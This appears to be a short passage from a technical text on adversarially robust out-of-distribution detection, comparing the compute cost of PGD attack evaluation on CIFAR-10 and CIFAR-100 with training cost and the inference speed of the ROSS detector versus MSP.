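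Testing against a strong attack can take more compute than training. Mirzaei and Mathis used a thousand PGD steps from each of ten random starting points, which requires 10,000 pairs of forward and backward passes per image. The 20,000 test images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 therefore require 200 million pairs, forty times as many as the hundred epochs of ordinary training.

Once trained on perturbed outliers, a detector runs as fast as any other that uses the same score. ROSS needs 25 forward passes per input, but Stoica and colleagues measured only 11.43 milliseconds per image, against 9.6 for plain MSP, because a graphics processor can handle the 25 copies at once. On a server whose processors are already full with other images, the time per image would be closer to 25 times that of MSP. Using five copies gave nearly the same resistance to attack.
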